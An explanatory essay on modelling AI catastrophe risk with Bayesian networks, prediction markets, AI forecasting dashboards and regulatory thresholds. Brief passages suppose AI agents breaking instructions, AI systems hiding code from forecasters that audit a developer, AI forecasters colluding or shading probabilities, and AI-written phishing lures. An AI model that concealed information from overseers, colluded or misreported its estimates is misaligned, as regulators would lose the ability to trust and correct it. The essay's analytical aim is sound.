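If progress could only be slow or rapid, the 2030 column would imply a 24% chance of rapid progress, since 0.24 × 1% + 0.76 × 0.08% is about 0.3%. The 2050 column would imply 25% and the 2100 column 38%. These chances should be the same, because all three columns use the same scenarios for progress by 2030. The mismatch may only reflect the use of medians, or futures in which progress is neither slow nor rapid. Putting these numbers into a network would require each expert's own probabilities for the scenarios.

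The panel also gave forecasts that a modeller can convert to other dates. The median expert put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 at 62%. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035, and a 25% chance that it will happen by 2031. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

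Some of the questions could serve as proxies. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025. For 2031, the median expert expects $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, with a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion in the rapid case. Losses of $70 billion would be only weak evidence of rapid progress. If the experts' uncertainty is equally wide in both cases and follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the likelihood ratio for rapid over slow progress would be about 1.6.

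A panel's main weakness as a source of current numbers is the time between surveys. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count as restricting an initial release, because the models were already out, but it might well have changed the forecasts. The institute planned to devote the next wave to the benefits of AI, and earlier waves covered subjects such as robotics and the economy, so it may be several waves before the institute repeats a question about risk.

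### Conditional pairs and called-off bets

Forecasting platforms let people update their forecasts at any time. On Metaculus, forecasters answer a *conditional pair* by estimating how likely U is if c happens and if c doesn't. Once c resolves, Metaculus annuls the branch whose condition was false and later scores forecasters on the other one.

Annulment reduces the reward for careful answers, though it doesn't reward dishonest ones. In a pair linking Q1 to H, the yes branch has a 71.5% chance of annulment. For the earlier example of a dramatic event with a 0.1% chance, it would be 99.9%, so a forecaster who works on that branch will almost certainly get no reward for it. Yet such unlikely warning signs may be the ones a modeller most wants to know about. The pair can also become inconsistent with the separate forecasts of c and U, because people can update one without updating the others.

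The equivalent in a betting market is a called-off bet. *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Sun, Hanson and colleagues, 2012) describes how it works. If the market price of H given a yes on Q1 is 4.79 cents, a buyer pays that amount. The buyer then receives $1 if Q1 resolves yes and H happens, nothing if Q1 resolves yes and H doesn't happen, and a refund of the 4.79 cents if Q1 resolves no.

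Such markets are rare. The blog Astral Codex Ten blames the nuisance of refunds and the greater popularity of sports betting. A buyer in this example would also have money tied up until mid-2027 if Q1 resolves no, and possibly until the end of 2030 if it resolves yes.

Combination bets, which pay only if several events all happen, are more common. Dividing the price of "Q1 and H" by the price of Q1 gives the probability of H given Q1, but the division magnifies small pricing errors. In the invented network the two prices should be 1.37 cents and 28.5 cents, which gives 4.8%. If the first price is one cent too low, the result is 1.3%, and if it is one cent too high, the result is 8.3%.

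Real prices are much less exact than that. *ParlayMarket* (Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2026) compared markets of similar size on Kalshi, a US exchange, and found that the average gap between the buying and selling price was 5.12 cents for single events and 11.89 cents for combinations. Someone who wants a combination asks dealers for a price, and each dealer uses a private model. The paper also found that some of the resulting quotes broke the laws of probability, for example by pricing two events together as more likely than one of them alone.

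### One market for every question

Ordinary betting also needs at least two people who want to bet on the same question. If a few hundred forecasters are spread over hundreds of links in a network, many links will never get a second bettor. Scoring people individually avoids this problem but leaves the modeller with many estimates to combine. The economist Robin Hanson designed the *market scoring rule* to solve both problems. Hanson (2003) explains in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* that the rule works like an automated trader when there are many participants and like an ordinary scoring rule when there are few.

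The market shows a current forecast, which anyone can change. The person who changes it receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one. In the logarithmic version, this comes to:

points gained = b × ln(new probability of what happened / old probability of what happened),

where b sets the size of the stakes. With b at 100, a trader who raises Q1 from 28.5% to 40% gains 34 points if it resolves yes and loses 18 if it resolves no. If 40% is the right probability, the expected gain is 3 points, so it pays to correct a mistake even if nobody else ever trades.

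Suppose a second trader lowers the forecast to 30%. If the question resolves yes, they lose 29 points, so the market's sponsor pays the two traders a total of 5. The sponsor would have paid the same if one person had moved the forecast straight from 28.5% to 30%. The cost depends only on the first and last forecasts, however many people trade in between.

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, also proves that only the logarithmic version of the rule guarantees that a bet on A given B leaves the probability of B unchanged. For example, an expert on the economic effects of cyberattacks may think that the chance of H after S, a serious incident, is 20%, not 15%. A bet that moves this chance to 20% raises the probability of H from 3.17% to 3.9% but leaves the probability of S, about which the expert may know nothing, at 15.5%.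 If S never happens, the expert neither gains nor loses.

A *combinatorial prediction market* applies this rule to every combination of its questions, using a single joint probability distribution. If a trader raises Q1 from 28.5% to 50%, the market immediately raises S from 15.5% to 19% and H from 3.17% to 3.66%, so the contradiction in the March 2027 example can't arise.

The automatic change can still be a mistake. If the trader raised Q1 because a new law requires developers to report incidents, agents are no more likely to misbehave than before, and S and H should stay where they were. The market would raise both anyway, and somebody would have to trade them back down.

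### DAGGRE and SciCast

Each additional yes-or-no question doubles the number of possible combinations of answers, so there are over a million with 20 questions and over a trillion with 40. A team at George Mason University, including Hanson, therefore stored the joint distribution as a Bayesian network. *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Laskey, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes an example with 18 linked questions about subjects such as Arctic ice, sardines and invasive insects. Listing every combination of answers would take more than 200 billion probabilities, but the network needed about 1,500. The volume of Arctic ice depended on its thickness and extent in the network, so a trade on thickness also changed the forecast of volume.

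The team also had to track how much each trader could afford to bet. Someone who pays $7 for a bet that returns $10 if A happens, and $3 for one that returns $10 if it doesn't, will get $10 back either way. A simple market would hold this money until A resolves. The team's software calculated the least money each trader could end up with across all their bets, and let them use that amount for new ones. This would matter even more in a market on long-term risks, where a trader might otherwise wait decades to bet again.

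The team ran two public markets, both funded by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. DAGGRE covered world events and ran from October 2011 to May 2013, with around 100 questions open at a time. SciCast, which covered science and technology, replaced it in November 2013. Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015) report in *SciCast* that it had more than 10,000 users and about 800 questions. In his Overcoming Bias blog post *See Our Combo Markets*, Hanson contrasts DAGGRE's exact consistency with the large contradictions that other markets for combinations allowed.

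The evidence on accuracy is less clear. George Mason University's *SciCast crowdsources forecasts science and technology events and innovations* (2014) states that in a two-year test on geopolitical questions, the method did 40% better than a simple average of forecasts. That test was presumably DAGGRE, which was an ordinary prediction market for the first 12 of its 20 months and didn't let people bet on combinations until October 2012, so the links between questions can't explain much of the improvement. IARPA's *Crowdsourcing Forecasts of Significant Science and Technology Events* says SciCast beat accuracy benchmarks by "up to 40%", but a maximum is little guide to typical performance.

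Participation was low in both markets. More than 3,000 people made at least one forecast on DAGGRE, but only about 20 were active on an average day. SciCast received about 200 forecasts a day, or one per question every four days. When SciCast launched, the team wasn't allowed to pay participants or give them prizes, which Hanson regretted in *Announcing*, on Overcoming Bias. In later experiments, small payments for participating produced large spikes in activity, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect. In the winter of 2014–15, the team offered the top 150 forecasters prizes worth about $64,000 in total.

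According to Wikipedia's *SciCast*, the project stopped in 2015 after losing its main IARPA funding, and a plan to reopen that autumn with another sponsor had not succeeded by January 2016. The closure shows that a free forecasting market of this kind needs a permanent sponsor, though it doesn't show that the method failed. Such a market also needs staff to write and resolve the questions.

Hidden nodes would also be a problem for a market on AI risk. M, the claim that agents often break instructions, never resolves, so nobody can settle a bet on it. If M has ten proxies, a network that includes M needs 21 probabilities. Leaving M out means linking the proxies directly to each other, which could take up to 1,023 probabilities. The market's operator could keep M in the network without allowing trades on it, but experts would still have to supply its probability tables.

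Rana and colleagues propose a market that learns the links between events from people's trades. It keeps one number for each event and one for each pair, which makes 210 for 20 events. The sponsor's expected loss grows no faster than the square of the number of events. The system remained practical in simulations and in replays of past combination bets from Kalshi, but it can't represent effects that involve three events at once. In the earlier example with two causes of M, either cause alone raised M from 10% to 65%, and both together raised it to only 70%. A model built from pairs that matched the 10% and 65% figures would give 97% instead of 70%.

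### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

Sun and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that prediction market traders don't have to be human. AI models can now answer hundreds of linked questions every week without losing interest, and the Forecasting Research Institute has begun to use them this way. In September 2026 it launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of catastrophic risk forecasts.

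AIRO uses the four models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall measure of AI ability, with at most one model per family. The dashboard started with two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and two from Anthropic, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources, and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The institute runs the whole process weekly and publishes the median for each question. The medians from 10 September 2026 were:

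| Catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| From any cause | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

These forecasts pass two checks. The risk from AI is never higher than the risk from all causes, and neither risk falls as the deadline gets later. But the forecasts are well above the LEAP experts' answers to a similar question. For 2050 and 2100, the AI models' forecasts are even higher than those the experts gave assuming rapid progress. A modeller who switched from the experts' forecasts to the AI models' would triple the estimated risk by 2050 without any new evidence.

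Changing models could have a similar effect on the dashboard. For an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, the four forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). If a new model replaced Opus 5 and gave 7%, the median would rise from 6% to at least 6.5%, even without any news. The institute could run each outgoing model alongside its replacement for a few weeks to separate the effect of news from that of changes in the panel.

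AIRO's conditional forecasts are especially relevant to causal models because they link a measurable proxy to a top outcome. Each forecasting model predicts the highest score any AI system will have on the capabilities index in six months. It then forecasts the risks assuming the score is higher or lower than its median forecast. On 10 September, the median forecast for 10 March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, the score it gave a one-in-four chance of being exceeded, its forecast of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. Applying that factor to the overall forecast of 0.47% gives about 0.67%.

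Splitting the forecasts at the median makes the weighted-average check easy. The score has a 50% chance of landing in each half, so the overall risk should be the simple average of the two conditional risks. If a model's forecast for the upper half is 1.4 times its overall forecast, its forecast for the lower half should be 0.6 times the overall forecast.

The short deadline also allows the institute to test whether forecasters change their forecasts by as much as they predicted, which the conditional trees study couldn't do before 2030. In March 2027 the institute could give the same four models the actual score and measure how far their forecasts move. Other news from those six months would also affect the forecasts, so it would help to run the models once with only the score and once with both the score and the other news.

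### Ordinary questions and conditional ones

The main evidence for relying on AI forecasters is their results on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically level with superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites. These questions often require judgement about one-off events. Astral Codex Ten describes AI forecasters as equalling or beating the best humans on ordinary questions, both in the Metaculus Cup and on ForecastBench.

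The institute acknowledges a weakness in the ForecastBench comparison, which is that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn of 2026.

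Another limitation, which matters more for risk models, is that forecasters see the current market price on ForecastBench's market questions. Dominus (2026) found in *The copier line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had beaten that price after adjusting for the number of attempts. The superforecasters' median hadn't either. A forecaster can therefore do very well by staying close to the price, but most questions in a risk network have no market price.

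The Forecasting Research Institute found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten, whose author spoke to people at the institute. The test had been run about a year earlier, and the models of the time seemed not to fully understand conditional questions. The people at the institute expected gradual improvement. They still thought AI was worse at these questions than top superforecasters, but wouldn't guess how it compared with the average smart person. They were working on a better measurement.

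One problem they described could affect AIRO directly. When a model is told to assume fast AI progress, it tends to raise all its AI-related estimates without working out what would follow. Some of AIRO's factor of 1.42 might come from this effect. A modeller could test for it by adding questions for which faster progress should lower the estimate, such as whether AI will still fail at some routine task in 2028. If those estimates rise too, the model isn't working out what faster progress implies.

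The institute is also testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can replay a game many times from the same saved position and count how often one event follows another, so they can score forecasts even for conditions that rarely occur. This helps with annulled branches, although skill at forecasting a game may not carry over to AI risk.

### Testing AI forecasters for coherence

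Coherence checks can be run before questions resolve, which makes them attractive for forecasts about 2050. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) gave AI forecasters sets of logically related questions and measured how inconsistent their answers were. For some checks, including one on conditional probabilities, the results correlated at over 0.9 with accuracy on questions that had resolved. Results on other checks were almost useless for predicting accuracy.

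Making a forecaster more coherent may still not make it more accurate. When the researchers had the models spend more computation on being consistent, the models improved on some checks but not others.

Newer models handle simple structures well. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most of the models it tested correctly understood questions where only one answer can be true, or where one event includes another, and called these abilities "already reliable and largely mature". AIRO's medians fit this description, since catastrophes caused by AI are included in catastrophes from any cause. A conditional forecast is harder, because the model has to assume that an event has happened even though it may give that event a low probability.

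A model that gives P(c), P(U) and both conditional forecasts in the same conversation can make them agree by simple arithmetic. Asking for each in a separate conversation is a better test of whether its forecasts are consistent. Answers also vary between attempts, so it makes sense to average several answers to each question before looking for contradictions.

A project with a Bayesian network can avoid many contradictions by asking for fewer numbers. AI forecasters could update their forecasts on the open questions every week. Experts would revise the tables perhaps once a year, or sooner after a surprise, and the network would calculate everything else. The project should still ask for a direct forecast of the top outcome and compare it with the calculated one. If the direct forecast of H rises from 3% to 6% over a few months while the forecasts on all the open questions stay the same,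 the forecasters may be reacting to a danger that the diagram doesn't include. Their written reasons are the first place to look for the missing arrow.

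## Using the model for policy choices and risk thresholds

Regulators want forecasts mainly to help them choose what to do. But taking an action changes a network's probabilities differently from learning that someone else has taken it. News that a law has passed is also evidence about what led legislators to pass it, whereas a regulator deciding whether to introduce the law wants to know only its effects.

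### Seeing a law pass and passing it

Pearl writes P(S | L) for the probability of S after learning that L is true, and P(S | do(L)) for the probability of S if someone makes L true. To calculate the second, the modeller deletes the arrows into L, as with the sprinkler earlier, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

Suppose we add a node L to the invented network, for a law that requires developers to report incidents. The law cuts the chance of S, the serious incident, by a quarter, from 40% to 30% if M is true (agents often break instructions) and from 5% to 3.75% if M is false. Legislators are more likely to act when agents misbehave, so the law has a 60% chance of passing if M is true and a 20% chance if M is false.

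If the law passes, the probability of M rises from 30% to 56%. If it fails, M falls to 18%. The chance of a serious incident is then:

P(S | L) = 0.5625 × 0.30 + 0.4375 × 0.0375 = 0.185

P(S | not L) = 0.176 × 0.40 + 0.824 × 0.05 = 0.112.

A regulator who simply imposes the law learns nothing about M, which stays at 30%:

P(S | do(L)) = 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.0375 = 0.116

P(S | do(not L)) = 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.155.

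| | With the law | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident (S), law observed | 18.5% | 11.2% |
| Serious incident (S), law imposed or blocked | 11.6% | 15.5% |
| $10 billion incident (H), law observed | 3.59% | 2.56% |
| $10 billion incident (H), law imposed or blocked | 2.63% | 3.17% |

All these numbers are correct, but a regulator who used the observed ones would reject a law that prevents a quarter of serious incidents.

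FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes a real forecast with the same problem. The company asked Claude Opus 5 about a US law, passed before the end of 2026, to pause the training of the most advanced AI models. Opus put the chance of AI causing more than $1 billion of damage at 62% if the law passed and 8% if it didn't. In its written reasons, Opus gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing and explained that Congress would probably pass it only after some major shock, which could also cause the damage. The difference between the two forecasts therefore doesn't show that a pause would make such damage about eight times as likely.

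People still infer policy effects from such pairs of conditional forecasts. Metaculus held a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had recently called for a six-month pause on leading AI development. Participants forecast whether more than ten organisations would be at the forefront of AI in 2030, and the median was 51% or 68% depending on hardware policies. The organisers described the gap as an effect of the policies, but part of it may instead reflect the conditions under which governments adopt them. On average, only five or six people answered each question.

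The Forecasting Research Institute's conditional trees didn't require causal links, so a high-scoring question isn't necessarily a good target for policy. For example, forbidding Joe Carlsmith to answer emails would prevent question MD30 from resolving yes, but it wouldn't make anyone safer.

### Ways to get a causal answer

One remedy is to condition on the common cause:

P(S | do(L)) = P(M) × P(S | L and M) + P(not M) × P(S | L and not M).

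The ordinary conditional forecast combines the same two forecasts of S, but weights them by the probability of M given that the law passes (56%) instead of the overall probability of M (30%). Forecasters could therefore forecast S for each combination of L and M and leave the weighting to the modeller.

M never resolves, so nobody can score those forecasts. Using Q1 instead doesn't solve the problem. Even if Q1 resolves before the law changes what developers report, the adjusted figures are 17.1% with the law and 11.9% without it. The gap is smaller than before but still has the wrong sign, because Q1 reveals only part of what legislators were reacting to.

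Conditioning on more variables may help. Astral Codex Ten points out that ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, far too many for human forecasters but manageable for AI. At least one company is trying something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. But conditioning on some variables would make the answer worse. If the law works by getting operators to contain incidents faster, comparing worlds with equally fast containment would hide its whole benefit. Forecasters should generally condition only on variables that are settled before the decision.

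Randomising the decision removes the problem, because a lottery result is no evidence about M. But legislators are unlikely to decide a national law by lottery. An agency could promise to settle 5% of close decisions by lottery and ask for forecasts about those cases, but it would have to annul at least 95% of the questions. It could also choose at random which developers must report first. This would produce real data, but the effect on a few developers may differ from the effect of a law that covers them all.

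The third approach is to ask for the causal effect directly. FutureSearch tells its AI forecaster to imagine advising the decision-maker and to forecast the outcome of each option separately, allowing for how other people would react. The company says this works only when a specific person is deciding, that person supplies the context, the decision is soon, and it is hard to reverse. Grant decisions usually meet all four conditions, but a pause passed by Congress doesn't, and FutureSearch acknowledges it hasn't fixed that example.

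The evidence for this approach is thin. FutureSearch, which sells the tool, bases its claim on the reasoning it has seen the forecaster give, and reports no test of the causal forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten, experts at the Forecasting Research Institute weren't enthusiastic about simply prompting for a causal answer. Only one option ever happens, so nobody can score the forecasts for the others.

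### Testing causal forecasts in a game

In Freeciv, the strategy game from the previous section, researchers can see what happens under every option. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's plan for using the game. Forecasters read a report on a game at turn 60 and predict events up to turn 270. To test causal forecasts, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing and play on. To test ordinary conditional forecasts, they can run many unaltered games and count how often two events occur together.

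Forecasts for a civilization that becomes a republic by itself should often differ from forecasts for one that the researchers turn into a republic, because the first may already be ahead in research. Comparing a forecaster's answers in the two cases would show whether it accounts for this difference. The released benchmark doesn't yet include the unaltered games needed for this comparison.

The institute has piloted the causal half with two changes to a game, making a civilization a republic and giving it 500 gold. For all nine AI models in the main comparison, taking the change into account brought forecasts slightly closer to what happened in the altered game. In a separate run, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, rose from 0.169 to 0.360 when it had to allow for the republic. That is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering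 50%. A dummy condition left the score almost unchanged, which Lee and colleagues plausibly take as a sign that the model was reacting to the change itself and not just to the word "if".

A larger test suggests that AI models are better at predicting the direction of an effect than its size. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) gave eleven models questions about changes to Freeciv games. Most predicted the direction better than chance. On a measure of size where an exact prediction scores 1 and predicting no effect scores 0, all eleven scored below 0 in the main setting, and the best, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08. Depending on the model, 17% to 35% of the predictions with the right direction were more than twice the true effect. The models' predictions also tended to shift as much for dummy changes as for real ones.

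Better knowledge of the game helped. GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 on its own and +0.13 with tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities. Nobody has such a manual for AI policy. Astral Codex Ten argues that the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting may be similar in the game and in reality, but this is a guess. Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, whereas companies can look for ways around a law.

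### From capability scores to risk estimates

A threshold is a point at which someone has agreed in advance to act, for example by delaying the release of an AI model. Developers' safety policies mostly base thresholds on what a model can do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson et al., January 2026) identifies several problems with such thresholds for hacking. Many depend on undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant". A model just below a threshold counts as safe, and it is often unclear whether the threshold assumes a novice or an expert attacker.

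Most of the policies also compare a new model with existing AI instead of with a world without AI. If each new model raised the risk by 10% over the last, no single model would look alarming, but eight in a row would more than double the risk. A few companies have used more specific measures. Magic's policy refers to a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks. An early version of OpenAI's policy proposed a measure based on a doubling of attackers' productivity, but the company later dropped it.

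Jackson and colleagues propose acting on the output of a Bayesian network instead. Capability tests would still inform some of its nodes, but other nodes would represent defences and attackers' behaviour. The final node could have states such as "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable", and a high enough probability of "intolerable" would trigger a response. Users could also vary one node at a time to see which advance in AI would bring the risk closest to the threshold, or which defence would move it furthest away.

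In their phishing example, they group the evidence about attackers under realistic content, targeting and personalisation, automated attack infrastructure, and the volume and scope of phishing, and look for countermeasures to each. Their network sketch includes nodes such as "AI Linguistic Mastery" and "Technical Email Filtering", which influence whether an employee opens a malicious email.

A phishing experiment shows why a capability score is not enough. In the experiment, 54% of people clicked on links in messages that AI had researched and written, about the same as for messages by human experts, compared with 12% for traditional phishing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of the phishing messages with no false alarms. If every message had to pass such a filter, only about 1.5% of the AI's messages would lead to a click. If the AI were just as persuasive but the filter caught only 75%,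 the figure would be 13.5%, more than for traditional phishing without a filter.

The network is only a toy model. Jackson and colleagues say there is no standard method for turning test results into probabilities for it. Their sample threshold refers to AI causing a "rapid or dramatic shift" in the threat landscape, and they concede that it has some of the vagueness they criticise. Even with a network to estimate how likely a given level of harm is, society still has to decide what level is intolerable.

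### What false alarms and misses cost

If someone can put a dollar value on both kinds of mistake, they can calculate the threshold for acting. Suppose the invented reporting law would cost $80 million, each $10 billion incident counts as a loss of exactly that amount, and smaller incidents are ignored. The law then prevents expected losses of $140 million if M is true and $17.5 million if M is false.

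A false alarm (passing the law when M is false) wastes $62.5 million, and a miss (not passing it when M is true) forgoes $60 million. These losses are almost equal, so the regulator should pass the law once the probability of M reaches 51%. In the original network, this corresponds to a 4.2% probability of H. A yes on Q1 would raise the probability of H to 4.79% and justify the law, while a no would leave it well below the 4.2% threshold.

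If the incident would cost $20 billion instead, the threshold falls to an 18% chance of M, and the regulator should pass the law immediately. A forecaster who estimated the law's effect at twice its true size, as AI models often did in Freeciv, would mistakenly lower the threshold by the same amount.

Needless precautions are easy to overlook because nothing dramatic follows. In one game that Li and colleagues describe, GPT-5.6 Sol recommended a tax rise to pay for defences. The attack never came, and the tax slowed the civilization's research. In another game, a player treated a possible loss as a certainty. Claude Opus 5 identified the mistake and recommended spending the remaining gold on one fortified defender, which saved two cities.

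Updating the estimate more often produces more false alarms. Suppose the true risk is just below the threshold and random error pushes the weekly estimate over it 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. Requiring two crossings in a row reduces this to about 12%, but delays the alarm by a week when the danger is real. Real errors often last longer than a week, so requiring a second crossing would usually prevent fewer false alarms than this.

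Accepting more false alarms makes sense when a miss would be catastrophic. Jackson and colleagues suggest in their workshop paper that thresholds may need conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates.

### Regulating AI development by forecast

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, June 2026) proposes using forecasts to trigger regulation. It argues that regulators may act too late if they wait for a dangerous capability to appear in tests. A government agency or its contractor would run several AI forecasters with read-only access to each leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. The forecasters would forecast specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, assuming that the developer's current and planned work continues.

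If the forecast risk rose above a set threshold, the most natural response would be to pause development of the most advanced models. Auditors would examine the developer during the pause, and work could resume once the forecast risk if work resumed had fallen for a fixed period. This sets a condition for ending the pause, which simple calls for a pause often lack.

The assumption that work continues is essential. In the variant of the invented network, the law has a 32% chance of passing, so an ordinary forecast of H is 2.89%, compared with 3.17% if nobody passes the law. If the regulator acts only above 3%, the ordinary forecast would not trigger action, partly because the forecasters allowed for the chance that the regulator would act.

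Abaluck's sample question shows how precise the forecasts would need to be. If OpenAI releases GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards, will an AI-assisted biological incident to which GPT-7 substantially contributed kill at least a million people by June 2029? But this is still an ordinary conditional forecast. OpenAI might omit the safeguards because it had become reckless, or because tests had shown that the model was harmless. Neither case would show the effect of omitting them from the model that regulators are actually considering. Abaluck agrees that forecasts of the effects of different regulations are more relevant in principle. He thinks conditional forecasts can show that some action is needed but not which one.

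The proposal does not specify a risk threshold. Abaluck says that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would clearly demand immediate action, but that even a modest risk might justify a shutdown. The 10% figure is therefore an extreme case and would be little use as a working threshold. It is a thousand times AIRO's September forecast for an AI-caused catastrophe within 12 months.

The headline number also depends on the rule for combining risks. Abaluck mentions using the largest single risk. For three independent catastrophes with a 4% chance each, that rule gives 4%, although the chance of at least one is 11.5%.

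### When people have a reason to shade the estimate

If a developer expects a risk forecast to stop its work, it has a reason to hide information that would raise the forecast. To counter this, Abaluck proposes audits, fines, loss of permission to train or release models, and criminal liability for deliberate concealment. AI systems might also hide code from the forecasters. Abaluck doubts that anyone can entirely prevent this, and wants the forecasters to allow for it in their estimates.

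The forecasters may have their own reasons to misreport their probabilities. Someone who fears losing access to a developer might report a number that is too low, and someone who wants a pause might report one that is too high. Scoring barely discourages small distortions. If a forecaster thinks the chance of H is 4.79% but reports 4.1% to stay under the 4.2% threshold, their expected Brier score worsens by the square of the difference, about 0.00005. They also won't receive that score until the end of 2030.

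Using the median of several forecasters makes it harder for any one of them to control the result. Abaluck would use AI forecasters with different origins and keep their identities secret from developers, partly to prevent collusion. The forecasters would run without outside network access and release only their probabilities, plus sealed explanations for the regulator. These restrictions would protect trade secrets but make it harder for outsiders to notice a forecaster shading its probabilities.

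A graded response could help as well. If a forecast of 3% led to extra tests, 4% to compulsory reporting and 6% to a pause, a developer would usually gain less from moving the estimate by a fraction of a percentage point than under a single threshold. Goodhart's law would still apply to the proxies behind the estimate.

### What the law asks for

Developers in the EU already have some duties to model risk, but they don't have to put a probability on a catastrophe. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow to comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to build scenarios for each major risk, model the risk with "at least state-of-the-art" methods, and estimate how probable and severe the harm would be.

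The code allows developers to estimate risks in words, for example by rating a risk "moderate" or describing it as unlikely but high in impact. Jackson and colleagues point out in their workshop paper that the code doesn't define the state of the art in risk modelling, and that experts don't agree on what it is. A developer could therefore probably comply without building a Bayesian network or writing any resolvable questions.

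The triggers in the code are also based mainly on capability. For each major risk, developers define measurable tiers of model capability and may add risk estimates. They can go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise they have to add safeguards and assess it again, and if necessary restrict or withdraw it. The EU's Joint Research Centre has proposed a dual trigger that combines capability with results on safety benchmarks. This would cover more of the relevant factors than capability alone, but neither part estimates the probability of harm.

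In the part of the code closest to forecasting, developers estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. They can give a date range or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and combined forecasts. They must also monitor how people use their models after release. At a meeting on 17 July 2026, officials discussed using such information in risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. In a causal model, that information could update the nodes for behaviour and harm, which pre-release tests cannot measure well.

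American laws take a similar approach. Jackson and colleagues explain that California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk and publish their assessments. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to disclose their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. If such reports covered agents that break instructions in ordinary use, they could make questions like Q1 much easier to resolve.

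The EU code also requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for safeguards that fail, capabilities that improve after the assessment, and limitations of the assessment, such as how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.

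## Testing whether the model deserves trust

Insurers can check a model of flood risk against flood records, but Jackson and colleagues note that models of AI catastrophe have no such record. People can still test parts of these models, including their forecasts of nearer events, their dependence on particular numbers, and how their estimates change as evidence arrives.

### Scoring the questions that resolve

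We can test a model by comparing its forecasts of proxy questions with the answers, but this test is less informative than it looks when many of the questions depend on the same hidden node.

Forty questions about one node in one period are closer to a single observation than to forty, because their answers all depend on the state of that node. Suppose that forty questions in the invented network depend directly on M, all with the same tables as Q1. The network gives each a 28.5% chance of a yes, so on average about 11 should resolve yes. But it predicts about 24 if M is true (agents often break instructions) and about six if M is false. A result of 11 is therefore unlikely in either case, even though it would make the forecasts look perfectly calibrated. If 24 resolved yes, the forecasts would look badly wrong, although the network predicts that result when M is true.

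A good score on separate questions also can't confirm the links. If the chance of a yes on Q1 were 28.5% whether or not M is true, Q1 would be worthless as a proxy, but its forecast and score would be the same. The difference appears only when we look at questions together. With the original tables, Q1 and its twin Q2 should both resolve yes 12.4% of the time. If they were independent, both would resolve yes 8.1% of the time. A modeller needs many such pairs, about different nodes, to tell these rates apart.

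The link from S, the serious incident, to the $10 billion incident is harder to test, but smaller losses happen more often, so a modeller could score forecasts of how often serious incidents lead to $10 million losses. For the same reason, the *Financial Times* columnist Tim Harford sees it as an advantage that AIRO, the dashboard of AI forecasts described earlier, also covers disasters much smaller than the death of a tenth of humanity. The modeller would still have to assume that the pattern found at $10 million continues up to $10 billion.

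A forecast can also be accurate but leave out an important question. Harford describes planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't consider whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. In a causal model, this would be an accurate number at one node with a missing arrow next to it.

### Checking against the past

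In a backtest, the modeller runs the model on past data and compares its output with what happened. For cyberattacks, Jackson and colleagues warn that sources differ so much on the damage that it's hard to know what the right output would have been. As criminals build AI into their work in ways that nobody can see, it's also becoming harder to find recent attacks that certainly didn't involve AI, which are the baseline for estimating what AI has added.

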